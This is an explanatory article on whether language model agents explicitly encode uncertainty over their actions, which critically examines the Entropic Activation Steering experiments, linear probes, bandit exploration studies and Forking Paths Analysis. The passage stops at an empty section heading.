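# Is uncertainty over actions explicitly encoded in the representations of language models?

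## What does it mean to encode uncertainty over actions?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers turn such a model into an agent by running it in a loop where software converts the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. An agent can be more or less settled on its next action. If it faced the same situation a hundred times, it might press the same button every time, or press each of two buttons half the time. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, concluded that language model agents "explicitly encode uncertainty over their actions in their representation space", meaning that numbers inside the network track, in a simple form, how settled the agent is. On a loose enough reading of "encode",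 this is true of practically any language model and hardly worth stating. Stricter readings make it a substantive claim, and they need different evidence.

### From language model to agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The software assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then generates a response one token at a time, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it has just computed. The response is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single request from the user can take hundreds of rounds, and the prompt gets longer with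 each one.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a format that research agents often follow. The model writes a thought and then an action, and the environment returns an observation. A thought is free text that changes nothing in the environment but becomes part of the context for everything the model writes afterwards.

Rahn and colleagues put this into notation. At step t, the model receives a prompt P_t and produces a completion C_t, which is its whole response, including any thought. A parsing function extracts the action a_t from the completion. The environment then returns text feedback F_t. The completion and feedback are appended to the old prompt to form the next one, so P_{t+1} = (P_t, C_t, F_t). In their experiments, each action is a press of one of two buttons with noisy payoffs. The model might write several sentences about recent scores before choosing Button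 2, and the parsing function extracts only the 2.

That parsing step discards nearly everything the model wrote. Two completions can share no sentences and still lead to the same action, while changing a single digit in a completion can lead to a different one. Randomness in the action is therefore distinct from randomness in the wording, even though it comes entirely from the wording.

### Action entropy and how to estimate it

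The action distribution gives the probability of each action, given the current prompt. Computing it exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all the completions that end in each action. There are far too many completions to do this, so researchers estimate the distribution by sampling. Rahn and colleagues draw 25 completions for each prompt, discard any without a valid action, and count how often each action appears in the rest.

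Action entropy boils the distribution down to one number, using Shannon's formula:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Entropy is a sum over the possible actions, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. For two actions, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Suppose 20 of the 25 completions choose Button 2 and 5 choose Button 1. The estimated probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or about 0.50 nats. That is 72% of the maximum, even though most people would call this agent fairly decided. Entropy changes quickly near certainty. A split of 24 to 1 gives 0.17 nats, a split of 25 to 0 gives zero, and 25 valid samples cannot produce any value in between.

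Estimates like these are noisy. Suppose all 25 completions choose Button 2, so the estimated entropy is zero. If the true probability of Button 1 were 11%, a unanimous sample would still occur about one time in twenty (0.89 to the power 25 is roughly 0.05). The true entropy would then be about 0.35 nats, half the maximum, so an agent can be somewhat uncertain even when the estimate is zero. The estimate from the 20 to 5 split is no more precise. A 95% confidence interval for the probability of the minority action runs from about 7% to 41%, which corresponds to entropies from 0.25 to 0.68 nats. More samples improve the precision slowly. With 100 unanimous completions instead of 25, the same calculation would give a true entropy of about 0.13 nats instead of 0.35.

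Averaging over many prompts cancels much of the noise, although a small downward bias of around 0.02 nats remains at 25 samples. The noise is a bigger problem when predicting the entropy of individual prompts, because even a perfect predictor of the true entropy would look imperfect when scored against noisy labels.

Action entropy is also easy to confuse with its neighbours:

- Action entropy is the spread over the actions that the software would carry out, given the current prompt.
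- Next-token entropy is the spread over the single next token, and it can be high when the action is certain, because a thought can open in a dozen ways and still end at Button 2.
- Uncertainty about the state of the world concerns facts outside the agent, such as which button pays more on average, and an agent with almost no evidence on that point may still press the same button every time.
- Confidence of being right is the probability that the chosen action or answer is correct, which can be low for an agent that never wavers and high for one that wavers between two good options.

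It is also disputed whether a spread of likely actions counts as uncertainty in the epistemic sense, meaning ignorance that more evidence would reduce.

### Hidden states, probes and steering vectors

Inside the network, each token of the prompt becomes a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in a large model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out in their survey of methods for interpreting and altering models, each layer makes two additions. An attention block adds information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a further computation at the same position. Leaving out some rescaling, with x for the vector that enters a layer and x′ for the one that leaves it:

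m = x + attention(x)

x′ = m + feedforward(m)

Each layer adds to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one token position and one layer. After the last layer, a matrix turns the hidden state at the end of the text into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into next-token probabilities. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a hidden state depends only on those tokens. The last token of the prompt is an obvious place to study decisions, because its hidden state can draw on the whole prompt and the model has not yet started its response. Rahn and colleagues take their hidden states from that position.

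A linear probe is a small predictor that sits outside the model:

ŷ = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. For yes-or-no labels, the researcher passes the result through a logistic function, which converts it to a probability. To build a probe for action entropy, the researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the hidden states, pairs each with its estimated entropy and picks the w and b that best predict the entropy. The model doesn't change. The researcher must then test the probe on held-out prompts, which were not used in the fitting, because with thousands of weights and a few hundred prompts, some w usually fits any labels perfectly, even random ones.

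Probes can find information in a model's hidden state that the model's answers don't express. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applies a logistic probe to questions about cause and effect, including some where the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense. In the failure the paper is named after, the probe recovers the answer that fits the evidence about 97% of the time, while the model's own yes-or-no answer, computed from the same hidden state, is right about 50% of the time.

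Information that a probe can decode but the model's answers don't reflect may still be present in the output scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the hidden state contain Z exactly, and let the scores for the two possible answers be 0 and Z − 2. The second score is then −2 or −1, always below the first, so the model gives the same answer every time, but the second score still determines Z. A probe would predict Z far more accurately than the model's answers do, even though the output scores contain the same information. Similarly, a probe can detect an agent's uncertainty about an action it always chooses, but the token probabilities may show that uncertainty too.

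A steering vector goes into the computation and changes it. During generation the researcher adds a fixed direction u to the hidden state at a chosen layer:

ĥ = h + βu

The multiplier β sets the strength. A common way to compute u, described by Zhang and colleagues, is to average the hidden states over prompts that show a trait and subtract the average over prompts that show the opposite. If adding u makes the trait appear in new text, the direction is related to the trait. It may still differ from the direction of a good probe's weights for that trait, since those weights are used only for prediction and may include corrections for unrelated noise.

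### Decodable, explicitly encoded, causally used

The claim that a model encodes its uncertainty can mean at least three things. A quantity is decodable if a trained probe of any form can recover it from hidden states on held-out data. It is explicitly encoded if a simple readout, here a linear one, can recover it and the same readout works across contexts. It is causally used if changing it in the hidden state changes the model's behaviour in the way we would expect from its meaning. Evidence for one of these is often mistaken for evidence of another.

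Encoding uncertainty over actions has to mean more than that the information is somewhere in the hidden states, because it nearly always is. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in standard transformer language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. The proof relies mainly on the fact that the distance between the two states is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that a random draw has no chance of landing in it. Some setting of the weights always separates the two prompts, so the distance can't be zero everywhere. The paper also showed that training by gradient descent doesn't push the weights into the thin set. Billions of comparisons on six real models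 found no two prompts with the same hidden state.

So the last hidden state determines the whole prompt, and the prompt, together with the model and its sampling settings, determines the action distribution. A decoder of unlimited power could reconstruct the prompt, run its own copy of the agent many times and estimate the action entropy. But it could also count the vowels in the prompt, and nobody would say that the model explicitly encodes that count. Recovering the entropy this way therefore doesn't show that the model explicitly encodes it.

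Real decoders have limits. Nikolaou and colleagues give an efficient method for recovering the text, but it needs the hidden states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last one alone as an open problem. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes a problem with a unique right answer that is hard to compute efficiently. Still, a large nonlinear probe can do a fair amount of computation itself. In the button task, it might pick out the past scores, work out how close the two averages are and estimate the entropy from that. Its success would then be partly due to its own computation.

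In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that a representation is more explicit the less work it takes to extract the information. For example, "the cube root of 125" and "5" refer to the same number, but the first has to be calculated while the second can be read immediately. On this view, computation makes implicit information explicit. Kirsh settled on a strict standard, that extraction must take constant time. Taken literally, this would disqualify almost every English sentence, because longer sentences take longer to parse. Explicitness also depends on who extracts the information. The cube root of 125 is nearly as explicit as 5 to someone who has memorised the cubes.

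Information theory has a version of the same idea. In Shannon's theory, processing a signal can never increase the information it carries about something else, so a later layer of a network can hold no more information than the prompt did. This makes the theory a poor guide to what the layers achieve. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces Shannon's ideal observer with one restricted to a chosen family of predictors. Processing can increase the information this observer can use, for example when one layer computes a sum that the previous layer held only as separate terms. How much the observer can use depends on the family. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that if the family includes all functions, representations that can be converted into each other are equally useful, and the hidden state has no advantage over the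 raw prompt. Choosing a family therefore means making a hypothesis about the form in which the information is present.

Linear readouts are a reasonable choice because both kinds of block in a transformer start by multiplying the hidden state by matrices, so a quantity that lies along a fixed direction is available to the next block in one step. This comes close to Kirsh's standard, with the rest of the network as the reader. It shows that the next block could use the quantity, but it doesn't show that any of its weights do. The definition also requires the readout to hold across contexts, because a probe that works for only one wording of one task may have found something that happens to correlate with entropy there, such as prompt length.

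Philosophers distinguish carrying information from using it in much the same way. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. People navigate using only the information about the streets, so on Yetman's account the map represents only the streets. A successful probe establishes the first condition, but establishing the others requires intervention.

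Information can be decodable from a model even when the model's accuracy doesn't depend on it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. A probe could decode the depth of nesting, and on harder versions of the task its predictions correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. Yet accuracy did not drop when the researchers removed the directions used by the probe from the residual stream. Accuracy depended instead on a single attention link from each closing bracket back to its partner. Blocking that link cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link. However, interventions inside the attention computation showed that the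 depth and distance directions do help determine where the model attends. The results therefore show that the model stays accurate without these directions in the residual stream, but not that it never uses them. The networks also had only two layers and were much simpler than a working agent.

At least one other quantity can be both linearly decodable and causally effective in a pretrained model. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses sequences from a process that moves between unseen states and emits visible symbols. Predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires tracking a probability for each unseen state, which is uncertainty about the state of the world in the sense above. Probes recovered these probabilities almost perfectly from the first layer onward, and replacing the relevant part of the hidden state shifted the model's predictions to match.

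To test whether an agent uses a representation of action entropy, we can push its hidden state along the supposed direction. Pushing one way should flatten the action distribution, and pushing the other way should sharpen it. The agent should also keep writing coherent thoughts and valid actions, because damaging the network could make its choices more random too.

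## What did the steering experiment behind the claim show?

The claim that agents explicitly encode their uncertainty comes from a steering experiment by Rahn and colleagues. They recorded a model's hidden states when it was more and less certain which of two buttons to press. They combined those states into a steering vector and added it while the model made new choices. The choices became more varied, and the model's written thoughts became more tentative.

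Rahn and colleagues presented the method, Entropic Activation Steering (EAST), at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. In the abstract of the June 2024 version, they described EAST only as a step towards interpreting how agents represent uncertainty. They added the phrase "explicitly encode" to the abstract later, although they had already concluded in the June text that a language model "possesses and uses an explicit representation" of its uncertainty about decisions. The experiments in the two versions are essentially the same, so the stronger wording in the later abstract doesn't reflect new evidence.

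### Agents that settle too soon

The two-button game is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only that arm's payoff. The goal is a high total payoff, but the agent doesn't know the arms' average payoffs, so it has to use some rounds to find out which arm is best. An agent that always picks the arm with the highest average so far can drop the best arm after an unlucky early result and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

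Language models of the time often failed in this way. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the harder version of its game, one of five buttons gave a point 60% of the time and the other four gave one 40% of the time. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 permanently stopped pressing the best button in more than 60% of its 500-round runs. The only combination of model and prompt that explored reliably was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a running summary of each button's average and an instruction to reason before answering. When the prompt asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button instead of a single choice, it tended to fail the other way, pressing all five almost equally often until the end. An agent can therefore have high action entropy and still explore badly.

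Rahn and colleagues used a simpler game with two buttons. Each press paid a random number of points from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Their main model was the open-weight Mixtral-8x7B. They prompted it to get as many points as possible and to explore enough to be confident about which button was better. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote a thought and then named a button, and the researchers carried out one valid action chosen at random from the 25 completions. They ran the game 65 times with average payoffs of 95 and 105, 65 times with 99 and 101, and 65 times with 100 for both buttons.

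In all three settings, including the one with identical buttons, the agent usually settled on one button within a few rounds, and the average action entropy fell quickly. In one published transcript from the identical-button setting, the agent settled on Button 1 after only four presses. Button 1 had given 101.28 and 94.06 points, and Button 2 had given 84.72 and 100.67. The averages differ by about 5 points, while random noise in such a difference has a standard deviation of 10. The agent wrote that it was now more confident in Button 1 and pressed it for the rest of the game, although it also said it would check Button 2 from time to time. When Button 1 later gave only 77.47 points, the agent incorrectly wrote that this was still above Button 2's average, which was about 92.7.

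Settling on one of two identical buttons loses no points, because both give 100 on average. The problem is the unfounded confidence, which can lose points when the buttons average 99 and 101. Even after 25 presses of each button, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 2.8 points, more than the true gap of 2, so fifty rounds are too few to tell these buttons apart reliably. An agent may have good reason to stop exploring near the end of a game, when it has little time left to use what it learns, but that reason doesn't apply in round five.

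Newer models don't always settle so early. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three of them a game with three arms. When the arms had meaningless labels such as "f4tjo5", the models' exploration was often close to that of UCB, a standard algorithm that favours arms it has tried less. In a version without noise, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost 16% and 15% of the points they could have lost, compared with 15% for UCB and 29% for the third model, OLMo-3.1-32B. The models also explored much more when payoffs were negative than when they were positive. The EAST experiments used positive payoffs, around 100, which is the condition that led to less exploration here.

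In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to find the one button out of four that usually showed red. With extended reasoning, several models drew conclusions from the evidence at least as well as people did. However, every model was worse than people at choosing which button to sample.

### Why a higher temperature didn't help

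The usual way to make a language model's output more varied is to raise its sampling temperature. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Rahn and colleagues raised it step by step in the game with identical buttons until no completion contained a valid action. The agent still committed early at every temperature where it could play. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw little benefit from a higher temperature with GPT-4. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 went the whole second half of the game without pressing the best button in 5 of 10 runs at temperature 0 and in 4 of 10 at temperature 1.

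Rahn and colleagues examined how the wording of a thought leads to an action. They stopped one run's thoughts after every token, generated many continuations from each point and counted how often the continuations ended in each button. In round 4, the odds of each button changed as the thought progressed. By round 17, the continuations led to the same button regardless of the wording.

A small calculation shows why temperature has so little effect in the later rounds. Suppose the model is about to name a button and gives "2" a probability of 99.9% and "1" a probability of 0.1%. Doubling the temperature changes these to about 97% and 3%, so the action entropy is 0.14 nats, a fifth of the maximum. But the doubling also applies to every other token in the thought and in the required answer format. With dozens of tokens that can each go wrong, the text can become garbled before the choice of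 button gets close to even.

The model's actions vary only if what it writes about its options changes, and random noise in the wording doesn't cause that change. EAST does better than temperature, but this alone isn't evidence that it acts on a representation of uncertainty, because changing the prompt can also make an agent explore more, as the one successful configuration of GPT-4 showed.

### How EAST builds its vector

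Rahn and colleagues built the vector from the 65 runs with identical buttons. At 50 rounds each, these give up to 3,250 prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the hidden state at the last token in layer 16, around the middle of the network, and the estimated action entropy. Write h_{k,t} for the hidden state in round t of run k, H_{k,t} for the entropy in that round, and h̄_k for the average hidden state over run k. The steering vector is then:

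u = (1/Z) Σ_k Σ_t H_{k,t} (h_{k,t} − h̄_k)

where Z = Σ_k Σ_t H_{k,t}

The subtraction inside the brackets leaves what distinguishes this round from the rest of its run. Multiplying by the entropy gives the most weight to rounds where the agent was undecided. Rounds with zero entropy add nothing to the sum, although they still count towards the run's average. Dividing by Z, the total entropy, normalizes the sum.

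The researchers first justified the subtraction by citing earlier work in which centring made steering more robust. In the later version, they reported that the subtraction was essential in preliminary experiments. They think the hidden states increasingly reflect the particular events of a run as the history in the prompt grows, and that subtracting the run's average helps isolate what the runs have in common.

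The usual difference-of-averages method in effect gives each example a weight of plus or minus 1. EAST extends this method with graded weights based on entropy, so nobody has to decide which rounds count as "uncertain".

The formula can also be written as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Within a run, the differences h_{k,t} − h̄_k add up to zero. Subtracting the same number from every weight in the run therefore changes nothing. If that number is the run's average entropy H̄_k, then for a run of T rounds:

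Σ_t H_{k,t} (h_{k,t} − h̄_k) = Σ_t (H_{k,t} − H̄_k)(h_{k,t} − h̄_k) = T Cov_k(H, h)

With runs of equal length, the whole vector is:

u = (T/Z) Σ_k Cov_k(H, h)

EAST's vector u is thus proportional to the sum, over runs, of the covariance between entropy and hidden state within each run. A coordinate of u is positive if that coordinate of the hidden state tends to be above its run average when entropy is high, and negative if it tends to be below.

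A run in which the entropy never changes contributes nothing to the vector, even if the agent is undecided throughout. A large entry doesn't mean the coordinate predicts entropy well, because covariance also depends on how much the coordinate varies. For example, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.1 with entropy gets the same entry as one with a standard deviation of 1 and a perfect correlation.

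An ordinary least-squares probe starts from the same covariances but corrects for correlations among the coordinates. If one coordinate varies with entropy only because it varies with another coordinate, the probe can give it little or no weight. EAST makes no such correction, so anything in the hidden state that consistently rises or falls with entropy during a run contributes to the vector.

The researchers steered the agent by adding βu, usually with β = 2, to the layer-16 hidden state of each token as the model generated its response. They left the altered states in place until the agent had acted. Later tokens could attend to these states, so the vector influenced the whole thought as it developed.

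### What the vector changed

The main test used 100 prompts from random rounds of games in which the two buttons had averages of 95 and 105 or of 99 and 101, in either order. Rahn and colleagues estimated the action entropy for each prompt from 15 completions. As they increased β, the average entropy rose substantially over a wide range before the completions stopped containing valid actions. Varying the temperature over its full range had almost no effect. In complete games, the steered agent was also much less likely to commit early to one button.

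Steering changed the model's thoughts as well as its actions. In one example, the unsteered model treated a good result from Button 2 as more reason for confidence and pressed Button 2 again. From the same prompt, the steered model wrote that both buttons still seemed variable and pressed Button 1 to find out more. Across many games, words such as "reinforces", "maximize" and "superior" were relatively more common without steering, while "variance", "volatile" and "uncertainty" were more common with it.

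More tentative thoughts aren't necessarily more accurate. In the published transcript of a steered game, Button 1 pays 127.07 on the first press, the highest score shown for either button. The agent later writes that Button 1 has never given an extremely high score and hasn't come close to Button 2's best of 119.97. The unsteered transcript also contains a mistake, about averages, so it isn't clear that steering caused this error. But the doubts in the steered thoughts can't have come from a careful reading of the record. The researchers note that EAST controls how much an agent explores but doesn't determine how much it should explore.

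To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect, they also shuffled the entries of the steering vector, which changes its direction but keeps its length and set of values, and added the result in the same way. The action entropy didn't change. This is good evidence against EAST merely damaging the network and making its choices more random, but it is a much weaker test of what the direction means. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a shuffled vector will typically be almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses, so a vector for "write cautiously" or "compare the options" would also be expected to affect action entropy more than the shuffled one. A stricter test would be to shuffle the entropies within each run and then apply the EAST formula, so that the control vector was still a combination of real hidden states.

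EAST worked best in the middle layers and peaked at layer 16, whatever the value of β. Rahn and colleagues took this as a hint that the model represents uncertainty over its actions there. But the peak shows where adding the vector has the most effect, which may not be where the information is clearest. As they point out, earlier work found the same pattern when steering other traits, including sycophancy and refusal, so the pattern may have more to do with steering in general than with uncertainty.

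*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found, across three models and four families of tasks, that strong steering vectors come from hidden states at the point where a model is about to produce the target behaviour. EAST uses the last token of the prompt, just before the thought begins, which helps to explain why it works. But this also suggests that the vector might capture the kind of thought the model is about to write, such as a comparison of the two buttons, and only indirectly the model's uncertainty about which action to take.

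The most interesting result is that the steering vectors still worked when the prompt's wording changed. The researchers wrote a second prompt in which the agent plays slot machines for dollars instead of pressing buttons for points. They built one vector from each version and tried both vectors on both versions, and all four combinations raised the action entropy. So the direction can't depend entirely on the word "button" or on one particular set of sentences. The researchers repeated the main experiments on DBRX, another open-weight model. It also committed early, and EAST again raised its action entropy well before valid completions became much rarer.

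### Does a working vector mean an explicit encoding?

Explicit encoding requires a linear readout that works on held-out data and across contexts. The EAST paper doesn't test for one, even in its appendix. Rahn and colleagues used the measured entropies to build the vector, but they didn't report how well any readout predicts the entropy of new prompts. They could have run the simplest test with little extra work, by projecting the hidden states from new runs onto u and checking how closely the projections followed the measured entropies.

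Steering can't replace this test, because adding a direction can make an agent less decided even if that direction doesn't indicate how decided the agent normally is. For example, a direction in the hidden state might make the model write more cautiously. Adding it could produce thoughts about noise and further testing, and so more varied actions. But in ordinary play, the model's position along that direction might depend mainly on the tone of the prompt and barely correlate with its action entropy.

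Averages over prompts hide how much the effect of steering varies between prompts. In a thesis on steering vectors, Braun (2026) found that they are effective on average, but that their effect varies in size from sample to sample and is unreliable for many behaviours. If EAST raised the average entropy from 0.10 to 0.35 nats, for instance, every prompt might have gained 0.25 nats, or half of them might have gained 0.50 while the others stayed the same. The first pattern would fit better with a general representation of uncertainty.

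Entropy can also rise because the agent's preference is moving from one button to the other. Suppose an agent presses Button 1 with a probability of 2%, and the added direction means "try the other button". As β increases, that probability might climb to 50% and then to 98%, so the entropy would rise from 0.10 to 0.69 nats and then fall back to 0.10. A direction that flattened the action distribution would instead take the probability to 50% and keep it there. The example in which the steered model switches to Button 1 is consistent with either explanation. So is the lower tendency to commit in complete games, because an agent that switched buttons every round would also look uncommitted. Plotting the probability of each button against β would help distinguish the two explanations.

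Rahn and colleagues also report no result for a negative β, which should make an undecided agent more decided. Testing this would require prompts from early rounds, because in later rounds the entropy is often already close to zero and can't fall much further. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, steered models both ways for a related behaviour. They asked models to list animals and found directions in the hidden states that predict a switch from one group, such as sea animals, to another. Pushing the models one way along these directions made switches more frequent, and pushing the other way made them rarer.

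EAST shows that a direction built from entropy can change an agent's behaviour. Steering isn't guaranteed to do this, even when probes decode the relevant information well. For example, in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that editing hidden states during reasoning gave only limited control over the action.

### Uncertainty, or just an early round?

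The steering vector might partly represent how early the round is, a possibility the EAST paper doesn't discuss. Entropy falls as the game goes on, so anything else that changes steadily over the game will vary with it.

For example, suppose a run has four rounds with entropies of 0.69, 0.50, 0 and 0, and one coordinate of the hidden state only counts rounds.

| Round | Action entropy | Counter | Counter minus its average |
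|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |

The total entropy is 1.19, so the counter's entry in the steering vector is:

(0.69 × −1.5 + 0.50 × −0.5) / 1.19 = −1.08

The counter gets a large negative entry even though the only information it holds about uncertainty is the round number. If a second coordinate equaled the action entropy exactly, its average would be about 0.30, and the same calculation would give it an entry of 0.31.

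With β = 2, steering in round 4 moves the entropy coordinate from 0 to about 0.6, close to its maximum, and the counter from 4 to about 1.8. The agent becomes less decided if the later layers respond to the entropy coordinate, but also if they respond only to the counter, since it then acts as it would in round 2, when it was also less decided. Steering would therefore have the same effect even if the entropy coordinate didn't exist.

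In a longer run, the overlap can be complete. Suppose the entropy is 0.6 nats in each of the first 5 rounds and zero in the other 45. The formula then gives exactly the average hidden state of the first five rounds minus the average over the whole run. Someone who wanted a vector for "early in the game" could build the same one without using entropy. Real runs don't follow this pattern exactly, because some agents settle later than others and the estimates are noisy, but Rahn and colleagues found that average entropy fell rapidly in every setting.

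Centring within runs doesn't solve this, because it removes differences between runs but keeps changes during a run, including those due only to the passage of time.

The hidden state doesn't need a literal counter to reflect the round, because the prompt gets longer and the list of past scores grows every round. The prompt also contains all of the agent's earlier thoughts, which tend to start tentative and become confident. The vector could therefore partly represent that the text so far sounds unsure. If so, adding it would make the model continue in that tone, and the unsure thoughts would then lead to more varied choices. Probes can be confounded in the same way.

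The word comparison is inconclusive. Several words more common without steering suit a late round, such as "repeatedly", "maintaining", "reaffirms" and "historically", and some words more common with steering would suit an opening, such as "starts", "tests" and "trials". But the steered list also includes "recalculate", "dropped" and "anomaly", which make sense only after some results have come in. In the steered transcript, the agent also keeps referring to earlier scores, sometimes wrongly. A literal belief that it is round 1 therefore looks unlikely, though a more general shift towards the model's early-round behaviour is still possible.

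Rahn and colleagues' best answer is to combine the shuffled control with the transfer between buttons and slot machines. The effect depends on a particular direction, and that direction isn't tied to one description of the task. This counts against explanations based on particular words, but it doesn't rule out the round number as an explanation, because the two prompts are nearly identical apart from the nouns and verbs. Both ask for a thought followed by an action, contain the same instruction to explore sufficiently, and describe a game with two options and one result per turn. A vector for "early in the game" should transfer between them just as easily.

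The data they had already collected would allow a direct check. For every round, they could also subtract the average hidden state that the 65 runs had in that round. Write h̄_t for this average and h̄ for the average over all runs and rounds. The centred state becomes:

h_{k,t} − h̄_k − h̄_t + h̄

A pure counter has the same value in round t of every run, so it cancels out. This leaves only whatever distinguishes a run that is unusually undecided for that stage of the game. The check would also take little compute, since the researchers estimate that computing the hidden states for the whole dataset took about one hour on their hardware and building the vector from them took almost no time. The paper reports neither this check nor any other control for the round number. If the new vector still raised the action entropy, the early-round explanation would be much weaker. If it didn't, the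 explanation would gain some support, although the new vector might also fail because so little variation in entropy remains in the later rounds.

This correction wouldn't account for the tone of earlier thoughts, since two runs can differ in tone at the same round. The researchers could control for tone by deleting the thoughts from each prompt, keeping the choices and payoffs, and measuring the entropies again. They could also use a game in which the payoffs change halfway through. If the agent's uncertainty rose after the change while the round number kept increasing, the two explanations would lead to opposite predictions about the hidden states.

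Nobody outside the original team seems to have published a replication of EAST. Guiomar and colleagues, for example, cite it as an earlier study of exploration but didn't rerun it. The direct evidence therefore still comes from two models, Mixtral and DBRX, in games with two options. The method is hard to extend much further as it stands because, as Rahn and colleagues acknowledge, it relies on discrete actions, which make the entropy easy to estimate by counting. When an agent writes software, 25 completions might contain 25 different edits, and a researcher would first have to decide which count as the same action.

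## Can hidden states show where a model is heading before it decides?

Steering experiments like EAST change a hidden state and record what the model does next. A more direct test is to use the unaltered hidden state to predict how settled the model is. The clearest attempts so far use models that reason in writing before answering a question, and treat the final answer as the action. Researchers stop the model partway through its reasoning, measure which answers it could still reach, and check whether a probe can predict this from the hidden state at that point.

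### Forking Paths Analysis

A model's reasoning usually leaves only one option by the time it writes its final answer, so the probabilities at that point are a poor measure of how open the question was earlier. In one example from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), the model's confidence is close to 100% at the last token but only about 40% at the first. The paper introduces Forking Paths Analysis to track such changes from token to token. Rahn and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale when they stopped an agent's thoughts after every token in the button game.

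The method starts from one complete response, which the researchers call the base path. They record the probabilities of the most likely tokens at every position. Then, at each position, they keep the text before it, insert one candidate token and have the model finish the response 30 times. They repeat this for every candidate with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten. A second language model extracts the final answer from each completion.

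Together, the completions give the outcome distribution at that position, meaning the probability of each final answer if the model wrote the text again from there. If p(w) is the probability of candidate token w at position t, and o_{t,w} is the distribution of final answers that follow it, then:

o_t = Σ_w p(w) o_{t,w}

Suppose a model has to name the British head of state and has written "The current year is". The next token is 2024 with probability 0.7 or 2021 with probability 0.3. If 27 of 30 sampled completions after 2024 end in King Charles, but only 3 of 30 after 2021 do, the outcome distribution before the year is chosen gives King Charles a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Once the model writes the year, that probability becomes 0.9 for 2024 or 0.1 for 2021. The year is a forking token because choosing it changes which answer the model is likely to give.

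This example counts all completions equally, whereas the published formula also weights each one by its probability. Taken literally, the formula counts likelihood twice, because the model already generates likely completions more often. This would shift the outcome distribution towards answers that the model reaches in predictable wording.

To find forks automatically, the researchers reduce each outcome distribution to a single number, its distance from the distribution at the start. They then fit straight segments to the resulting curve, allowing jumps between segments. If the evidence favours at least one jump by more than 9 to 1, they conclude that the path contains a change point. The method can miss a switch between two answers if both are equally far from the starting distribution.

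One question involved an actress born on June 19, 1972. Before position 34, GPT-3.5 was most likely to end with the right answer, Robin Tunney. At position 34 it named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and nearly all the probability moved to her as the final answer. The researchers found at least one such change point in 63% of questions about joining the last letters of names, 43% of questions from the general knowledge test MMLU and 30% of algebra problems from the AQuA set, but in none of the coin-flip puzzles. Some change points came at tokens that look trivial, such as an opening parenthesis.

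Resampling takes a lot of compute. For a base path of 200 tokens with an average of 1.5 candidates per position, the model has to generate 9,000 completions. At about 100 tokens each, that is 900,000 tokens, consistent with the roughly one million per base path that Bigelow and colleagues report. A probe that predicted the outcome distribution from a single hidden state would avoid nearly all of this computation.

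Next-token entropy also takes little compute, but it mostly reflects how much the wording could vary. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) illustrates this with one long solution to a competition maths problem. The researchers estimated the model's chance of ending with the right answer at 128 line breaks, then used two signals to pick ten places each where that chance might change. The places picked by entropy captured a total change of 0.44, and six of them fell where success was already certain. The second signal came from interrupting the model to ask for its answer. The ten places where its reply changed most captured 1.56.

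### A probe for the outcome distribution

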